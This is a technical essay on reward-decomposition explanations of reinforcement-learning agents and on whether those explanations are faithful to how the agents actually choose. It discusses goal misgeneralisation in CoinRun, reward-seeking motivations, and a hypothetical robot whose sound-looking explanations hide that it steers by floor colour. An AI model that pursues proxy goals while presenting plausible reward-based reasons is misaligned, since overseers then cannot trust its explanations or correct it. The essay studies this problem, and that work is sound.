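| | Lateness | Energy | Near contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (penalty per unit) | 1 per minute | 0.1 per Wh | 10 per near contact |
| Contribution to choosing the corridor | +4 | +0.6 | −2.5 |
| Share of all contributions | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Penalty at which the choice flips | below 0.475 | none | above 18.4 |
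| Choice without this term | ramp | corridor | corridor |

Each term's share is the size of its contribution divided by the summed sizes of all the contributions, here 7.1 points. It measures how much of the total difference between the two routes comes from that term, counting differences in both directions. Dividing by the net lead of 2.1 points instead would give lateness 190 per cent and near contacts −119 per cent, and these percentages would grow in size without limit as the lead approached zero.

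Terms that cancel each other distort the share. Suppose the designer rewards the robot for distance covered and penalises wheel wear, and the longer ramp route earns 30 points more for distance but loses 30 more for wear. Each term would account for 45 per cent of the contributions, although the two sum to zero. An MSX would also list wheel wear first. Merging the two terms before computing the explanation solves the problem, but only if someone notices it.

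### The weight at which the choice flips

A stakeholder who thinks the robot cares too little about people may want to know how much more a near contact would have to cost before the robot took the ramp. Let $\Delta m_i$ be the difference between the two actions in the expected discounted metric $i$. If everything else stays fixed, the choice flips at the weight

$$w_i^* = -\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\Delta_j}{\Delta m_i}$$

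For near contacts this is −(4 + 0.6)/(0.3 − 0.05) = −18.4, so the present penalty would have to rise by 84 per cent, to 18.4 points, to change the choice. The penalty for lateness would have to fall by more than half, to below 0.475 per minute. No penalty on energy can change the choice, because a higher one favours the corridor further, and without any the corridor still leads by 1.5 points. The percentages do not depend on units, so they can be compared fairly across terms.

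The calculation takes little computation because the critics need no further training. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan and colleagues keep the weights outside the critics, so they can recompute the total for any combination of weights. They also note that the predictions hold for the agent's current policy, and re-weighting them does not show what to expect once the agent has optimised its policy for the new weights.

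Suppose the robot could also wait outside the corridor until the crowd thins. Waiting adds 2 minutes and lowers the expected near contacts from 0.3 to 0.15, which is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds 13.3 points per near contact. The present penalty is lower than that. With a penalty of 20, waiting and then taking the corridor scores −4 − 1 − 3 = −8, the ramp scores −8.6, and the corridor without waiting scores −9. The flip calculation predicts the ramp at this weight, but a retrained robot would wait. The 18.4-point threshold applies only to one choice under one policy, but it is a useful first estimate for anyone who wants to revise the reward.

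### Removing a term

Another test is whether the agent would have chosen differently without a given term. For the robot, only removing the lateness term changes the decision. The test gives misleading results when the metrics behind the terms are correlated. If the reward also had a term for missed handovers, it too would favour the corridor by 4 points, because late robots miss handovers. The robot would then still take the corridor if either term were removed alone, so neither would seem to matter, although removing both would send it up the ramp.

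For continuous actions, a plain yes or no is too coarse. MacGlashan and colleagues measure how far the action would move. In their ideal version, the developer trains one agent with the full reward and another without term $c$, and the distance between their actions in state $s$ is the influence of the term. Retraining for every term would be expensive, so they replace it with a single small step of policy improvement from the current action $\bar a$:

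$$I_c(s) = \lambda \left\| \nabla_{a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{a} Q_{\neg c}(s,\bar a) \right\|$$

Here $Q_{\neg c}$ is the sum of all the term values except the one for $c$, $\lambda$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla_a$ gives the direction of change in the action that raises the value fastest. To compare terms, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the sum of all the influences and call the result fractional influence.

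Since the Q-value is a sum, the difference in the formula is $\nabla_a Q_c$. A term's influence is thus how steeply its own value changes around the chosen action. A term can add thousands of points to the Q-value and have almost no influence if it adds nearly the same number whatever the agent does, like the robot's points for completing a delivery.

The shortcut can give two reward terms equal influence even if removing one would change the behaviour far more than removing the other. If the best possible action is strictly within the motors' limits, no small change to it raises the sum of the terms, so their gradients cancel out there. With only two terms, the gradients must be equal and opposite, and each term has a fractional influence of exactly 50 per cent, whatever its weight. The shares can differ when there are more terms or when the policy is not exactly optimal, and real policies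 seldom are. Even then, influence measures only each term's local pull on the action and does not predict what a retrained agent would do.

### Averages over many states

All these measures describe one decision. A developer can average them over many states to describe the agent as a whole, but the result depends on how they are averaged. If the corridor saves 4 minutes on half of the trips and adds 4 minutes on the other half, the average contribution of lateness is zero, even though lateness may have determined the choice on every trip. Averaging the absolute values avoids this problem but no longer shows whether lateness counted for or against the corridor.

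The average also depends on which states go into it. A well-trained agent avoids danger, so it rarely visits the states where a safety term matters most. MacGlashan and colleagues give the example of a simulated two-legged robot walking over obstacles. At all but two points in one run, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling. The exceptions were when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it had become stuck and the penalty kept it standing. An average over the run would make the penalty look minor, but a plot over time shows when it had more influence.

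Averages are more useful for following an agent through training. In the same task, the penalty for falling dominated early on, and the predicted reward for walking forward was close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging the robot from trying to walk, so they retrained it with a weight on the penalty that started at 0.01 and rose to 1. Over ten runs, the robot made more forward progress early in training than one with a constant weight. The diagnosis led to a change that worked, which is better evidence for the measure than a plausible chart.

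### When learning aids outweigh the goal

Lunar Lander's reward includes learning aids, which researchers call shaping rewards to distinguish them from the real goal, a safe landing. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained two agents that consistently landed safely, and examined the reasons for their actions. In a typical case, the rocket was near the pad and the agent fired the main engine rather than doing nothing. The MSX consisted mainly of the aids for speed and distance, and the rewards for the real outcome hardly counted, even though the danger of crashing should have mattered most at that point. They found the same pattern at other decision points.

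MacGlashan and colleagues saw something similar in a version of the game with continuous actions, using fractional influence averaged over ten training runs. The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell. The aids for position, angle and speed kept a large influence to the end, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent might be relying on them too much.

A developer has good reason to check for this, because an agent that relies on its learning aids may pursue them where they conflict with the goal. But the figures do not prove that it would. A term value assumes that the agent follows its policy after the first action, and a competent policy can usually still land after one wasted step. The risk of crashing is then nearly the same for both actions, so it contributes little to the difference between them, even if the penalty is large. The crash term's influence is small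 for the same reason, since its value barely changes between nearby actions when all of them are safe. Retraining with weaker learning aids would show whether the agents depended on them.

The RDX was easier to interpret for the agent trained with HRA. This agent crashed, and shortly before a crash it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine. The RDX attributed this preference to lower penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. HRA had learned each term's value separately, and ending the flight early keeps all of these penalties small.

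### From reward terms to input features

The contribution of −2.5 for near contacts does not reveal what in the robot's surroundings made it expect them. Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022), in *BEERL*, connect the two by dividing each term value among the features of the state. In a common form of such a division,

$$Q_c(s,a) = b_c(a) + \sum_f \phi_{f,c}(s,a)$$

where $b_c(a)$ is a base value for the action and $\phi_{f,c}$ is the part credited to feature $f$. The robot's forecast of near contacts might owe most of its size to a camera's count of people and the rest to the time of day.

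The method computes these attributions both before and after applying the weights, and the results can differ greatly. In one test, a cart had to balance a pole, with a weight of 0.2 on the cart's position and 0.8 on the pole's angle. Most features contributed more to the value for position before weighting, but the angle dominated afterwards. In Lunar Lander, where the weights ranged from 0.03 to 100, the contributions to the fuel terms almost vanished once the weights were applied. A developer can use the unweighted attributions to check whether a critic has learned sensible forecasts, and the weighted ones to see what drove the choice.

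*BEERL* also summarises the attributions in a focus value, which measures how well they match the developer's list of features that ought to matter for each term. If the robot's forecast of lateness gave a large credit to floor colour, the focus value would fall and reveal a problem that the RDX does not show. Correlated features are a problem here too. If the corridor is crowded at midday, the critic can base its forecast on the count of people, the clock or both, and the division of credit between them is little help in predicting what would happen on a quiet holiday.

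### Agents that take the weights as an input

So far, the designer has set the weights before training. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent can instead receive the weights as an input, called a preference, along with the state. One network then covers many trade-offs, and the user can ask for a faster or a more careful robot without retraining it.

An explanation of such an agent is valid only for the current preference, because changing the preference rescales every contribution and changes the later actions on which the term values depend. If the delivery robot takes weights as an input and a user sets the penalty for a near contact to 20, the robot waits for the crowd to thin. The RDX for the corridor then becomes +2 for lateness, +0.6 for energy and −2 for near contacts. Rescaling the old contributions would have given +4, +0.6 and −5, which wrongly favours the ramp. The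 critics must therefore also take the preference as an input.

Rosero, in *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, lists several open questions for these agents, including how explanations should adapt as preferences change, how to keep them readable with many objectives, and whether existing measures of explanation quality still apply.

Other methods produce a set of policies for the user to choose from. Ideally, this is a Pareto set, in which no policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Such sets soon become too large to inspect one policy at a time. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) groups the policies by both their returns and their behaviour. It represents each policy's behaviour by the five states in which the choice of action most affects the policy's expected return, as HIGHLIGHTS does. An evolutionary algorithm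 then searches for groupings that are compact in both returns and behaviour. Across four simulated tasks, the range of groupings it found was clearly better than a standard clustering method's in one task, slightly better in two and slightly worse in the fourth.

Their case study of a car on a motorway shows why returns are not enough to tell policies apart. All 12 policies in the set avoided collisions, so the trade-off was between speed and keeping to the right-hand lane. When the policies were grouped by returns, the groups matched those based on behaviour hardly better than chance. Three of the fastest policies had similar returns, but two of them overtook flexibly while the third always stayed well behind the car in front. A user who saw only the returns would have thought these three policies were the same choice.

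### TREX: behaviours behind a trade-off

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to identify which recurring behaviours of a preference-driven agent produce its trade-off between objectives. They tested the method on three simulated robots, each with two objectives. HalfCheetah runs on two legs and has to balance speed against saving energy. Swimmer has a similar conflict in water. Ant walks on four legs and earns points for distance along each of two axes. The agents to be explained, called experts, were transformer networks that predict the next action from the sequence so far.

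For each of three preferences, (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), the researchers recorded 25 runs of up to 500 steps, with 5 per cent random actions. They cut the runs into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, used the expert's network to convert each piece into a list of numbers, and sorted the pieces into three to six clusters of similar movement. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the expert from all the recordings, and another network for each cluster, using everything except that cluster. They attributed any change in what the imitator achieved to the behaviour left out.

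For objective $i$, the relative loss is $\Delta R^i = (R^i_{\text{all}} - R^i_{\text{without}})/R^i_{\text{all}}$, so a negative value means that the return rose. A score then measures how far the removal shifted the trade-off:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \left| w_1\,\Delta R^1 - w_2\,\Delta R^2 \right|$$

The formula printed in *TREX* has $\Delta R^1$ in both places, which must be a misprint, because with equal weights it would give every cluster a score of zero, and the reported scores reach 0.488. The corrected version agrees with the accompanying text, where the aim is to find objectives that move in opposite directions. It also reproduces the scores for Swimmer and most of those for Ant. Two of the Ant scores reported for equal weights match weights of 0.25 and 0.75 instead. The scores for HalfCheetah match only if the weights are left out, so they are not comparable with the others. Recalculating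 all the scores does not change which cluster ranks first under any preference.

In HalfCheetah, the largest shifts occurred with equal weights. The last column gives the recalculated score.

| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1,781 | 2,129 | – |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) | 0.24 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) | 0.15 |
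| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) | 0.20 |

Rajapakse and colleagues watched the recordings and found small, slow hops in cluster 0 and long, fast strides in clusters 1 and 2. This fits the results for clusters 0 and 2. Without the slow hops, for example, the robot ran faster and used more energy. (The discussion in *TREX* states this result the wrong way round.) The result for cluster 1 does not fit, because removing its fast strides also made the robot faster. The imitators trained without cluster 0 or without cluster 1 each achieved a weighted total of about 2,100, higher than the 1,955 of the imitator trained on all the clusters, so neither behaviour can have been essential to the trade-off that the user asked for.

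In Ant, the score is low for a behaviour that serves both objectives. With equal weights, removing the robot's fast diagonal walk reduced the return by 14 per cent on one axis and 13 per cent on the other. The two losses cancel in the formula, so the walk scores only 0.004. Rajapakse and colleagues intended this, because a loss on both objectives may only reflect poorer training data, but a low score therefore does not mean that a behaviour is unimportant. In Swimmer, removing clusters changed the return for distance by up to 68 per cent and the return for saving energy by less than 5 per cent. At the preference (0.75, 0.25), no removal made much difference in either HalfCheetah or Swimmer.

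The method takes a lot of computation, with 42 networks trained for the three robots, and it explains the imitators rather than the experts. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ. At the preference (0.25, 0.75) in Swimmer, the imitator trained on all the recordings scored 69.8 on distance, while the expert it was meant to copy scored 51.3. That gap of about 18.4 points is nearly as large as the biggest change in the imitator's score from removing a cluster, which was 19.5 points.

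## Why an explanation can match the objective and miss the computation

Subtracting term values produces a list of contributions whether or not the agent computed them. For the delivery robot, the list is +4 points for lateness, +0.6 for energy and −2.5 for near contacts. One kind of agent uses these numbers to choose which way the robot turns, but in another kind, a developer could delete the network that produced them without changing the turn.

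### Four levels

An explanation that cites reward terms can be true of the written reward, the outcomes of the behaviour, the agent's learned estimates, or the computation that selects the action. The table gives a claim about the delivery robot for each of these.

| Level | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | One near contact costs as much as ten minutes of lateness. | Read the reward's code |
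| Outcomes | The corridor costs 3 points on average for near contacts. | Run many trips through it |
| Estimates | The critic predicts −3 points for near contacts in the corridor. | Read the critic's output |
| Selection | The prediction of near contacts made the corridor less likely. | Change the prediction inside the agent and see whether the choice changes |

An explanation is objective-consistent if it describes the reward and the outcomes correctly, and faithful if it correctly describes how the agent selected its action. Estimates can support an objective-consistent explanation only if they are accurate, and a faithful one only if the agent acts on them. HRA's estimates in CliffWorld were badly wrong about outcomes, but the agent did use them to select its actions. A critic that a developer adds to a finished agent can be accurate without having any effect on which actions the agent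 selects.

Agreement between an explanation and an action is weak evidence that the explanation describes how the agent chose the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* proves a version of this for robots that write out their reasoning. If the reasoning determines the action, then changing "stay in lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning must make the vehicle turn right. When a robot's reasoning determines its actions in this way, a perfect judge will always find that the two agree. But agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning determined the action, because a robot could write consistent reasoning and compute its action by a path that bypasses it. Similarly, the contributions of an agent's reward terms may add up in favour of the chosen action even if they had no part in choosing it.

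### What different agents compute

An agent trained with drQ adds its network's predicted term values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. If a developer changed the corridor's near-contact value from −3 to −6, the corridor's total would drop to −9, below the ramp's −8.1, and the robot would take the ramp. The RDX is therefore faithful about the final addition, but it does not show how the network turned a camera image into the number −3. The RDX would be the same whether the network had counted people or registered the colour of the floor.

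A DQN trained on the summed reward computes only the totals, −6 and −8.1, and chooses the corridor because its total is 2.1 points higher. Extra critics can afterwards divide the totals among the reward terms, but the agent doesn't compute or use the resulting differences of +4, +0.6 and −2.5 when it chooses.

A policy trained with PPO turns the state directly into a probability for each action, so it does not need the totals. Changing the critic's −3 to −30 after training would not affect the robot's choices.

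Agents that plan can be much easier to explain this way. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe PlaNet, which has one learned model of how its surroundings change and another of the reward. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where they lead, estimates the reward along the way and refines the most promising ones. If its developers split the reward model by term, each term's contribution would come from the same numbers PlaNet used to select the action. The contributions could still be wrong about the objective. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is biased, a better model of the surroundings can do harm, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

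### Looking behind the term values

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents one of several methods for explaining where the term values come from. It extends reward decomposition with a causal model of the state, in which some components influence the agent's rewards and actions, while others, such as the score on a game's screen, are visible but should influence neither. For each reward term, a network learns a mask that keeps the relevant components and hides the rest. Training favours masks that keep enough information to predict the reward, keep little else, and overlap little with each other.

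The method has two versions. R-Mask learns its masks by predicting rewards. Q-Mask learns them together with the agent's action values, and the agent receives only the masked state. Q-Mask therefore restricts what can affect the action, but the hidden parts of the state can still have an effect because the network computes the mask from the full state, and the mask's shape can carry information about them.

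R-Mask gave the clearer pictures. In the Atari game Gopher, where the agent earns 0.8 points for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, its masks picked out the player's character and the gopher. But when the agent saw only what the masks kept, it made the same choice in about 85 per cent of cases in Gopher and only 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. In the cases where its choice changed, the masks had hidden something that mattered to the original choice.

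Q-Mask's pictures were less tidy, and its agent scored lower in Ms. Pac-Man, with 19.8 points against 27.9 for R-Mask. Lu and colleagues suspect a flaw in Q-Mask, that it led the agent to connect its behaviour with changes in the displayed score. But if an agent does use the displayed score, a faithful explanation should show that, and a mask that leaves the score out describes the game better than it describes the agent. In a simpler task with known causes, Q-Mask matched those causes better than R-Mask. Both versions assume that the reward has several terms, and they work less well when those terms depend on each other.

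### One total, several sets of reasons

Even knowing the outcomes perfectly does not settle the explanation, because the designer decides which reward term each point counts toward. Suppose the robot spends 3 of the ramp's 6 penalty minutes climbing. A designer who attributes slow climbing to limited battery power might count those 3 points as energy instead of lateness.

| Reward term | Ramp, original | Ramp, re-booked | Contribution, original | Contribution, re-booked |
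|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | −6 | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Energy | −1.6 | −4.6 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Near contacts | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Sum | −8.1 | −8.1 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

This changes the minimal sufficient explanation, whose main reason for taking the corridor is now saving energy instead of saving time. The corridor's drawback is still 2.5 points, but the energy saving now outweighs it and the time saving alone does not.

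Both ways of dividing the reward into terms give the same sum at every step, so an algorithm that trains on the sum would produce exactly the same network in either case, given the same random numbers. Nothing in that network can therefore justify choosing one explanation over the other.

The general case works the same way. Let the designer add $g_c$ points to each term $c$ at every step, with $\sum_c g_c = 0$, and let $G_c(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of these additions after action $a$. The contributions become

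$$\Delta'_c = \Delta_c + G_c(s,a_1) - G_c(s,a_2)$$

The changes cancel in the sum, so the lead stays at 2.1 points, but the individual contributions can take any values that add up to 2.1. For example, the designer could move points between the three terms at the moment of the turn so that each contributes +0.7. With $K$ terms, the total reward fixes only the sum of the contributions, so $K-1$ of them can be chosen freely.

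The problem also affects drQ, even though it uses its term values to select actions. In the tabular version, both ways of booking the reward produce the same updates to the sum of the term values, so two robots that start with the same estimates would make identical choices throughout training. Their term values would differ, and so would their explanations, though each explanation would be faithful to its own robot.

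Showing the metrics removes much of the ambiguity. The ramp takes 4 minutes longer and uses 6 watt-hours more, and no re-booking can change either figure. The re-booked energy term combines watt-hours with minutes of climbing, which a reader would notice if the explanation listed both, but not if it gave only points under the heading "energy".

A reward term's name may also reveal little about the designer's priorities. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A designer may penalize near contacts out of concern for pedestrians, or only because they believe crowds slow the robot down.

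### Re-bookings that change no contribution

Some re-bookings are harmless. The most important example comes from potential-based shaping, a kind of learning aid that assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the designer adds $F$ to the energy term and subtracts it from lateness. Over a trip of $T$ steps, the potentials in between cancel:

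$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever a trip ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the robot is now, so it shifts the values of all actions equally. With a potential of 5 at the junction, the energy values fall from −1 and −1.6 to −6 and −6.6, while the lateness values rise from −2 and −6 to 3 and −1. The contributions are still +0.6 and +4.

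On average, these are the only re-bookings that leave every comparison unchanged. If a re-booking shifts all actions in each state equally, then $G(s,a) = -\Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$, and the points moved at each step must be

$$g(s,a) = G(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[G(s',a')] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

which is the expected value of $F$. Moving the climbing minutes fails this test because it affects one route and not the other. Even a harmless re-booking changes the term values themselves. In the example, the corridor's lateness value becomes positive although lateness only ever costs points, so a chart of term values would mislead where a chart of contributions would not.

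### When the agent has learned another goal

Dividing the same total reward into different terms changes the explanation without changing the agent. An agent can also earn its reward in training by pursuing something that is only correlated with the reward, and then no division of the reward into terms describes what the agent pursues.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The agent gains or loses no points for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to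 random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

The explanation that the agent moved right because this led to the coin would have matched both the reward and the outcomes in the training levels. Seeking the coin and running to the right earned the same points there, so testing the agent on more levels of the same kind could not have shown which it was doing. Even scores from changed levels can be hard to interpret. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than pursuit of the coin.

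A list of reward terms can also lack the relevant entry. In a second game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. The reward has no term for keys, so an explanation by reward terms cannot show that the agent had learned to collect them. It could still reveal a problem, because a detour for a useless key delays the next chest, and an accurate RDX would therefore contain a drawback and no advantage.

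The CoinRun agent's critic had learned yet another goal. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stayed there. The policy reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. An explanation based on the critic would have been wrong about the reward, which depends on the coin, and about the policy, which kept moving right. But the permeable wall was new to both networks, so the experiment does not show how often a critic and its policy disagree under ordinary conditions.

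More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The reward was the same throughout, and adjusting its weights would not have fixed the failure. An RDX would not have led a developer to vary the training levels, because it is based on the assumption that the agent pursues the reward.

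Other methods also assume that researchers know the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that researchers can recover a model of the environment from a sufficiently capable agent's policy and goal, which could reveal what the agent predicts. Inferring a goal from behaviour is the task of inverse reinforcement learning, where several goals often fit the behaviour equally well.

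### Inside a puzzle-solving network

Researchers have recently examined how a trained policy chooses actions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agents use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and learn without a built-in model of the game. An agent loses 0.1 points per step, so the obvious reward-based explanation for choosing a short route is that it loses fewer points that way.

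Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first established that such an agent plans. They trained simple classifiers to read from the network's activity where the agent would go and which way it would push each box. They then used the same signals to edit the plans in 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in the other half they were for pushing a box. Edits to the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits of similar size. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent, which indicates that the plans help to select the actions in both cases.

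*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network makes its plans. Parts of the network called path channels mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in a given direction. When the researchers wiped the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. The network extends each plan square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. When two plans compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

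The plans do not include the step penalty. If they did, activity should be weaker along longer routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no such pattern. The network usually picks the shorter route because a shorter plan takes less time to connect the box with the target. To test this, the researchers built a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13, and started the network with both plans complete except for the last two squares. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer plan was missing three squares and the shorter plan two.

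In ordinary play, the explanation that the agent took the shorter route to save points correctly describes the reward and the outcomes. It probably also describes the critic's estimates correctly, since Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic likely counts the active squares in the plans. But the agent's choice of route depends on which plan connects first, not on the penalty for each step.

One could describe the race between plans as the network's way of accounting for the penalty, but only as long as the shorter plan wins, and the experiment shows that it doesn't always. The two descriptions conflicted only when Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's internal state by hand, and they call the mismatch benign. The evidence that the shorter plan can lose comes from a single level, though they found the same planning mechanisms in four other networks that they trained independently.

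Studies of language models have produced less detailed results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model that moves through a grid towards a goal. They found an internal map of the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions broadly fitted this map. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that activating the relevant features in the original model recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This suggests that training mostly drew on abilities the model already had. A reward term might therefore explain why training strengthened a behaviour but not how the model produces it.

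### Is the reward represented in the policy?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent will not, in general, aim at its reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not be about reward. In one of his examples, a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the network is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens the computations that deal with them.

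Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward favors those that pursue whatever accompanies reward in training just as strongly as those that seek reward itself. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that heads for red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. CoinRun is an example, and so is the Sokoban network. The step penalty probably taught that network to save steps, although its plans do not represent the penalty.

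Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. The argument does not cover PlaNet, which chooses its actions by predicting reward. An agent trained with drQ also compares estimates of reward when it acts. Convergence theorems such as the one for drQ require the agent to try every action in every state, and Turner objects that no agent in the real world could do this, since some actions would destroy it.

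In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a more general account, in which training favours any internal pattern that produces behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Seeking reward is one such pattern, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls it a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and needs no unnecessary intermediate reasoning. If some agents do seek reward, Turner's conclusion is too strong for them. That still would not make an RDX faithful, because a policy could seek the total reward without representing lateness and near contacts separately.

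If Turner is right, reward terms can still explain how a policy came about. The penalty for lateness may be why training strengthened the robot's turn into the corridor, even if the finished policy has no representation of lateness. To find out, a developer would have to retrain the robot without the penalty, because the finished policy's term values measure what its actions earn, not how it learned them.

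### Where agreement with the objective is enough

For some purposes, the computation does not matter. A building manager who wants to know whether the robot comes too close to people can count near contacts in the logs without knowing what happens inside the network. People who disagree about whether the reward should penalize a near contact as much as ten minutes of lateness are arguing about priorities, which can be read directly from the written reward. A faithful explanation might be less useful to them, because learning that a blue floor makes the robot more likely to turn left would not help them decide how heavily to penalize a near contact.

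Objective-consistency is therefore a reasonable standard for auditing past outcomes and debating priorities, but people may conclude more from an explanation than it supports. "The robot took the corridor to save time" is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a person might choose for the same reason. It suggests that the robot weighed time against safety, and accurate figures make it more convincing without making it more faithful.

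Suppose again that the robot has learned to follow the colour of the floor, which is blue in the corridor. An auditor checks a year of trips and finds that the forecasts match the logs and that the corridor was the better choice every time. The auditor then calculates from the weights that the robot should switch to the ramp once the corridor averages more than 0.51 near contacts per trip, and the operator relies on this figure.

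Then a canteen opens next to the corridor, and near contacts rise to 0.9 per trip. The corridor now scores −2 − 1 − 9 = −12 points, against −8.1 for the ramp. The robot takes the corridor anyway because its floor is still blue.

Critics retrained on the new trips would reveal the mistake. Near contacts would contribute −8.5 points and the total would be −3.9, so the RDX would show that the ramp was better. The old critics would still predict 0.3 near contacts and produce the usual explanation for every trip. Raising the penalty would not change the finished policy, and retraining it could produce the same behavior if blue still marked the better route in the training simulator.

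*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* likewise argues that AI systems that behave very similarly in training can produce radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated the behaviour. The auditor could not have found the problem in the logs, because the route with the blue floor had always been the one with the better score. To find it before the canteen opened, the auditor would have had to change the floor colour and the crowding separately and see which one the robot followed.

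## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers who explain reinforcement-learning agents have often skipped the kind of experiment that would have exposed the robot's reliance on the blue floor. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed explanations based on saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The survey found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

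Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim about agents trained to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. These agents open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball through it, and saliency maps are bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If they have, the bright region should move with the tunnel when the wall is mirrored. It did not, even when the ball and paddle were mirrored too. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but do not explain its behavior.

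The same caution applies to an RDX, which is only a hypothesis about how the agent chose until someone tests it. Five tests are available, listed from weakest to strongest by the evidence they provide about the agent's computation.

| Test | Procedure | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum check | Add up the term values and compare them with the agent's own value estimate | The parts account for the total | Whether each part is right |
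| Simulation check | Force each action many times and measure what every reward term pays | The forecasts are right | Whether the agent uses them |
| Situation test | Change the surroundings so that a stated reason disappears | The choice depends on the circumstances behind the reason | How the network reaches the choice |
| Re-weighting test | Scale one term value inside the agent | The agent selects actions by its term values | Where the term values come from |
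| Internal edit | Change the network's representation of a metric | That representation affects the choice | What else affects the choice |

The sum check and the simulation check can only support the claim that an explanation is objective-consistent, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from the other three.

### Checking the numbers

The sum check takes almost no work, and a large gap between the two totals means that something is wrong with the critics. A small gap, such as the 3.13 per cent that Alabdulkarim and colleagues reported, is weaker evidence that the critics are right, because errors can cancel. If the robot's critics put the corridor's lateness at −4 instead of −2 and its near contacts at −1 instead of −3, the sum is still −6, but the drawback for near contacts shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.5. Agents trained with HRA or drQ always pass, since their Q-value is the sum of their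 term values. The HRA agent in CliffWorld would have shown no gap, even though its term values were badly wrong.

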